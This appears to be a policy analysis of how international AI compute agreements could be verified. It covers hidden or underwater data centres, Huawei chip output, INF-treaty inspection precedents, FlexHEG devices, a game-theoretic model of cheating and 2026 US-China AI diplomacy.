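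Underwater data centers have received attention partly because China already has some. Highlander runs commercial modules on the seabed off Hainan, each with about 400 servers. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be the main obstacle because large training runs need constant hands-on maintenance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

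A state could install many spare chips and connections at an underwater site instead of repairing failed ones, but this would be slow and expensive. Teague and colleagues think that heat from a working site would rarely be detectable at the surface. Satellites would be more likely to detect the site during construction, because only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need similar pressure hulls, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues think a state would be more likely to choose an underground or disguised site on land.

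### People and paper trails

Even a well-disguised data centre needs people to build, supply and run it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents. These methods can also expose false production figures, which satellites can't detect. For example, an engineer at a packaging plant may know that the plant never registers the night shift's chips.

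Baker and colleagues point out that suppliers' records could also reveal an undeclared data centre, because data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips. Payment records can provide similar evidence. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, which borrows ideas from anti-money-laundering work, suggests combining data on building permits, electricity and water use, job advertisements and satellite images to find suspicious sites.

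Most of the public databases it lists are American, such as the government's surveys of building permits and electricity. China could therefore use open sources to look for undeclared American data centres more easily than the United States could look for Chinese ones. American agencies would have to rely more on spies, intercepted communications and informants.

Each of these sources has limits. Large training runs produce distinctive traffic between chips, but that traffic stays on the site's internal network, which the operator can disconnect from the internet. Small sites employ fewer people and buy less equipment, so informants have less to report. A state can also choose staff it trusts, divide the work so that few of them understand its purpose, and treat any report to a foreign inspector as espionage. A treaty could require states to protect whistleblowers, but that protection would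 depend on the government they had reported.

Intelligence that doesn't prove a violation can still tell inspectors where to look. Baker and colleagues suggest combining satellite images and open-source reports with inspections of suspect sites. A state would then have to hide a site from every source at once, for years. There is no good published estimate of how often a determined state would succeed, because the relevant capabilities are mostly classified.

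### What 5% of Huawei's output could do

Suppose that Huawei makes the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects in 2026 and that Beijing leaves 5% of them off its declaration. The hidden chips would have the capacity of 44,000 H100s. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, would amount to

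44,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

Epoch AI believes that most leading training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, which would double the total to 2.7 × 10²⁶. Weak software or poor connections between the chips would reduce the total.

The table shows how long the hidden chips, using 16-bit arithmetic, would take to reach various limits. The treaty limits come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. The European and Californian thresholds trigger legal duties, whereas the treaty limits are bans.

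| Operations | Where the limit appears | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | The draft treaty | 16 hours |
| 10²⁵ | Another treaty proposal; the EU's AI Act | 1 week |
| 10²⁶ | California's 2025 law on frontier AI | 2 months |
| 10²⁷ | Two other treaty proposals | 22 months |

A state that hid 5% of the chips could therefore defeat the stricter treaties within days. Even under the loosest treaty, it would need less than two years, or about 11 months if it used 8-bit arithmetic.

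The hidden chips would provide a lot of computing power by the standards of 2024, but little compared with the largest data centres of 2026. In 90 days, they could do about three and a half times the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations that Meta reported for training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The largest AI data centre in the world had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 now has about 1.1 million, and in 90 days, all of it could do about 26 times as much computing as the hidden chips.

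If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, the hidden chips could match that run after about three years. If it only halved each year, matching the run would take nearly five. The hidden stock would probably grow in the meantime. If Beijing hid 5% of Huawei's projected output every year through 2028, it would have about 130,000 H100-equivalents.

A single site with 44,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide. At Horinger's rate of power use, it would draw about 92 megawatts, nine times the level at which satellites reliably find undisguised data centres. Epoch AI's projections for a Horinger building with Ascend 950DTs imply a higher draw, about 160 megawatts.

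The state could instead spread the chips over ten or more sites of less than 10 megawatts each. Each site would hold roughly 5,000 chips, and Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of about that size might carry out a large training run together. The run would be slower than at a single site, and each extra site would add staff, suppliers and cables that could reveal the hidden chips.

A state might also hide the chips inside a declared data centre. A satellite study could easily miss another 44,000 H100-equivalents at a site as large as Horinger. Inspectors would have a much better chance of finding them, because they could count the racks and, as Baker and colleagues suggest, check the building for hidden rooms.

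## Would states that make their own chips agree to be checked?

Inspectors can count the racks in a data centre only if the government lets them in. A state that buys its AI chips abroad may agree to inspections to keep its supplier, but a state that makes its own doesn't have that reason to agree. The history of arms control suggests that it may agree anyway. The United States and the Soviet Union built all their own nuclear missiles, and from 1988 each let the other station inspectors outside one of its rocket factories.

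### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. To check that the Soviet Union wasn't making more, up to 30 American inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant in Votkinsk day and night. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

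Votkinsk was a difficult case because it still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. The Americans could not enter the factory, but they could check vehicles large enough to carry a missile, X-ray the missile canisters and have up to eight of them opened each year.

START, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, required a unique identifier on each mobile missile. The country that built the missile supplied the number, and inspectors arriving at short notice compared the missiles at a base with the declared list. An inspector who found one missile that wasn't on the list could prove a violation without counting the whole arsenal. A registry of serial numbers for Ascend chips would work the same way.

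### Trusting an instrument in the host's building

Soviet officials worried that the X-ray machine at Votkinsk would reveal more about the SS-25 than the treaty allowed, and in March 1990 they sent missiles out of the plant without a scan. The two governments then settled the dispute by agreeing on how the machine would operate.

A host fears that a foreign instrument will collect secrets, and the inspectors fear that the host has altered it while they were away. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on detectors for nuclear warhead material that would show only a red or green light, but they never put the system into regular use. Another remedy is to build several identical instruments and let the inspectors randomly choose one to use and another to take home and take apart.

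The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this problem helps explain why arms control is so rare. An agreement has to reveal enough to show compliance, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. Aarne and Petrie think FlexHEGs, the tamper-resistant devices they propose fitting to AI chips, could ease this trade-off by reporting only whether a chip followed the rules.

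### How chips differ from missiles

Huawei is likely to make about 4,000 Ascend AI chips a day in 2026, so one day's output would exceed the total number of missiles eliminated under the INF Treaty. Chips are also harder to inspect for because one fits in a briefcase, whereas inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile.

Missile plants also had one customer, the armed forces, whereas AI data centres serve banks, hospitals and software companies. These customers would bear some of the costs of inspection and have trade secrets to protect. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent, because its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants under rules that let the owners shield confidential information.

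Changes of use are the hardest thing to check. Soldiers need time and heavy equipment to put extra warheads on a missile, and inspectors can count the warheads afterwards. An operator can switch a chip from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model in minutes, without changing how the chip looks. AI chips are easier to inspect in one respect, because a cheater would have to hide thousands of them for a large training run, while a single hidden missile can destroy a city.

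### Does domestic supply remove the leverage?

Some argue that offering chips in return for checks is the best way to bring a reluctant state into a verification scheme, but that the offer stops working once the state can make its own chips. The Gulf deals support this, since companies there accepted American conditions to get Nvidia's chips. China's response to the H200 suggests that the offer no longer works there. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November 2026 of "a paucity of orders" for the chip as China builds its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also thought Chinese chips were "probably many years behind". China is unlikely to accept inspections to get better chips if it turns them down when no inspections are required.

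Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers keep getting more out of each chip, which makes access to the best hardware a weaker bargaining tool. But computing power is still scarce in China, and Washington could also offer access to foreign memory and manufacturing tools. In May 2026 Beijing was trying to prevent new American tariffs and export controls, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), so relief from them still has some value.

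Washington has not publicly tried to trade that relief for verification. When Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in September, the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The INF Treaty shows that a state can have leverage over a rival without controlling its supply. The United States couldn't cut off Soviet missile production, but it could offer to remove the Pershing II missiles that Soviet leaders feared. In an AI agreement, the United States could offer to limit its own AI development, which China would have reason to want even if it made every chip it used.

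### Or does it make a state more willing?

The opposite argument is that a state will accept mutual checks only once its rival can't switch off the chips it uses. If Chinese data centres depended on American chips with expiring licences and the agreement broke down, China could be left without computing power while American data centres kept running. A state that makes its own chips can sign knowing that it would still have computing power if it left.

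Cold War history gives this argument some support. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. But the Soviet Union kept refusing intrusive inspections of its nuclear forces until Mikhail Gorbachev changed its policy in the 1980s, so having a secure arsenal was not enough to make it open its factories to inspectors.

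China's record is similarly mixed. Beijing complained about possible backdoors in Nvidia's H20, which is consistent with a fear of remote shutdown. In September 2026, after Huawei had nearly caught up with Nvidia in chips sold in China, the two governments set up an AI dialogue. But Trump and Xi were also meeting unusually often that year, and concern about AI incidents was growing, so the timing is weak evidence that making its own chips made China more willing to talk. Beijing had not offered to let Americans inspect its data centres.

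The argument also applies only to checks that can stop a chip. A rival can't use a power meter or a usage log to shut chips down, so a state could accept either before it becomes self-sufficient. It might still refuse for fear of espionage.

Leverage over chip supply explains one-sided bargains, such as those in the Gulf, better than it explains agreements between rivals. For mutual checks, the record slightly favours the view that secure domestic supply helps, but shared fear probably matters more than either leverage or secure supply. Baker and colleagues point to the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could have a similar effect. Even then, they argue, states might be reluctant to cooperate if they couldn't check each other, because a state that showed restraint alone could end up at a disadvantage.

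### Sharing control of the rules

FlexHEGs could serve two kinds of agreement. In a verification agreement, the devices only report. Any state can break the rules or stop reporting, and the others respond by imposing sanctions or leaving the agreement too. In a ruleset agreement, the devices block forbidden work themselves, so the states have to decide who can change the rules.

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, chips accept new rules only if every member of a small group of approvers has signed them. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs. Each set of rules expires after, say, three months, which forces everyone to install the latest version. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a subset of them, such as a majority, could extend the old ones. This would prevent any single state from shutting down everyone's data centres by refusing to sign.

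It is hard to choose how many signatures an extension should need. With three approvers and a majority rule, two could threaten to let the third's chips lock by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly approve stricter rules, then secretly extend the old rules for some of its own chips and report those chips as lost.

Even a fair voting system leaves the question of what the rules should protect. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises that states might make:

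- **A balance-of-power guarantee** keeps any state from getting far ahead in AI, for example by capping computing power or requiring states to share their leading models.
- **A sovereignty guarantee** lets the leader stay ahead but commits it not to threaten others' security, for example by developing technology that would undermine their nuclear deterrents.

A leading state would prefer the sovereignty guarantee because it would give up less. A state that is behind might doubt the guarantee, since the leader could later invent unforeseen weapons, and by then the other state would be too weak to object. Checking the guarantee over the long term could mean monitoring a country's whole research system. The United States leads China in computing power, so the two would probably start from opposite positions.

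### Leaving the agreement

A ruleset makes a sudden exit difficult, because a state can't rewrite the rules on its existing chips by itself. But Aarne and Petrie concede that nothing technical would stop a country with its own chip industry from making new chips without the devices. They expect such an exit to be gradual enough for others to react.

A state that makes its own chips might build up unrestricted computing capacity quickly after leaving an agreement. Suppose China left and Huawei stopped fitting verification devices to its chips while keeping up its 2026 output. After three months, it would have made unrestricted chips equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. If Huawei connected them well and ran them at 40% of rated capacity, the chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. Other states would have a few months to respond if they noticed the change at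 the factory.

Aarne and Petrie mention that states could deliberately divide the chip supply chain so that no bloc could make advanced chips alone. China is instead working towards making them on its own, and it is hard to see why Beijing would give up factories it has spent so much to build.

Arms control has always had this weakness. The INF Treaty did not physically prevent Russia from making banned missiles. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, and the United States later concluded that Russia had built a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Both countries had still benefited from the treaty for three decades.

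### When would cheating pay?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when an agreement between two rival blocs would hold. If both keep to it, each gets a value of 1. If one secretly breaks it, the other eventually finds out and a race begins. The model has three quantities:

- *U(W)* is the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement.
- *P(doom)* is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a war or loss of control over AI.
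- *P(W|D)* is the probability that the side that broke the agreement first wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race counts as zero, and so does a catastrophe. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Cheating then pays only if the cheat's chance of winning is above 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. Here is the same threshold for other assumptions:

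| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Cheating pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Fast detection helps by giving a cheating state less of a head start. Between equal rivals, instant detection would reduce the cheating state's chance of winning to about 50%. That would be enough to deter cheating in the first four rows but not in the last, so better verification could not make an agreement hold if governments valued victory as highly as the last row assumes.

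If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, cheating isn't worthwhile even for a state that is certain to win. By the inequality, the risk, P(doom), must be above 1 − 1/U(W), where U(W) is the value of winning. That limit is one-third if winning is worth 1.5. The appendix gives the limit as 1/U(W), which doesn't follow from its own condition. If winning were worth 4, the appendix's limit would be 25%, but at a 30% risk a state certain to win would still expect 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 from cheating, well above the break-even value of 1.

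In the model, defeat by a rival is also worth no more than a catastrophe, which makes agreements look more stable than they are. If defeat were worth 0.5 instead of zero, the threshold in the main example would fall from 74% to 61%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that real states can cheat a little or refuse one inspection without ending the agreement. The model's inputs are assumptions about what governments want and fear, and rival governments may disagree about the risk.

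In the model, domestic chip factories matter because they affect a state's chance of winning a race. A state with its own factories could keep making chips after being caught, while one that imports all its chips would soon lose its supply. Hidden production would also delay detection. But China's factories produce only a small fraction of the computing capacity that Nvidia's chips provide, so China may have a poor chance of winning even if it starts first.

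That makes the United States the harder side to persuade. If it had an 80% chance of winning outside an agreement and winning was worth 1.5, it would gain from joining only if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the stronger side.

The model gives some reason to prefer agreements that only verify. If a state breaks one, its rival can respond at once with its own unrestricted chips. Under a ruleset, a state that had secretly learned to unlock its chips could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked. The drawback of a verification-only agreement is that both sides keep large amounts of computing power ready for a race if it fails.

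### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2025, the United States and China took opposite public positions on international AI rules. In February, China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit, but the United States refused to. In July, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. In September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

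Trump and Xi then met three times between May and November 2026. After the Beijing summit of 13 to 15 May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two leaders had agreed on "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". China's Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for consultation.

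A formal AI dialogue came only with Xi's visit to Washington in September. The two governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI".

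Neither commitment requires a government to declare its chips or admit inspectors. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

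On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could eventually lead to a modest form of verification. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if trusted devices were scarce, states could use them only to run safety tests on finished models, so that each side could believe the other's results without monitoring the whole training run.

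When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work.

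Checking that promise would be harder than checking a data centre. Aarne and Petrie consider putting a FlexHEG in a drone to show that the drone needs a human's approval, but they call the idea speculative. A state would have to prove, without revealing how the rest of the drone works, that it couldn't swap the FlexHEG for an unrestricted chip once a war began.

Export controls are still handled separately. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips continued after the meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

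### States without chip industries

An agreement between the large powers would give a state such as Malaysia or Kazakhstan some protection, because a catastrophe caused by those powers' AI race would not stop at their borders. The state might also get better access to AI. Aarne and Petrie describe a way to share a leading model with other states' protected devices. Those states could use the model privately but not copy it, and the sender could not take it back.

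A small state would have much less control over the rules. Under a ruleset, its imported chips would stop working normally if it failed to install the approvers' latest update, and it could not leave by making its own chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting smaller states act together as one approver, which would give the group a veto. But its members would first have to agree, and governments that depend on American or Chinese technology could come under pressure from their supplier.

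The devices could include safeguards for these states. If a chip needed a licence from only one of several major powers, no single power could switch it off. A permanent set of basic rights could also let small clusters run any calculation, even after the current rules had expired. Aarne and Petrie think this would be very hard to build into early versions.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, while the other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. An AI agreement risks creating a similarly unequal division between the states that write the rules for chips and those that buy the chips.

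Chinese chip production gives smaller states a second possible supplier. In July 2026, China also signed AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Chatham House advises middle powers to spread their digital infrastructure across like-minded countries because American policy has become unpredictable. If the United States and China enforced the same rules on every chip they sold, a buyer could no longer avoid the checks by switching supplier.
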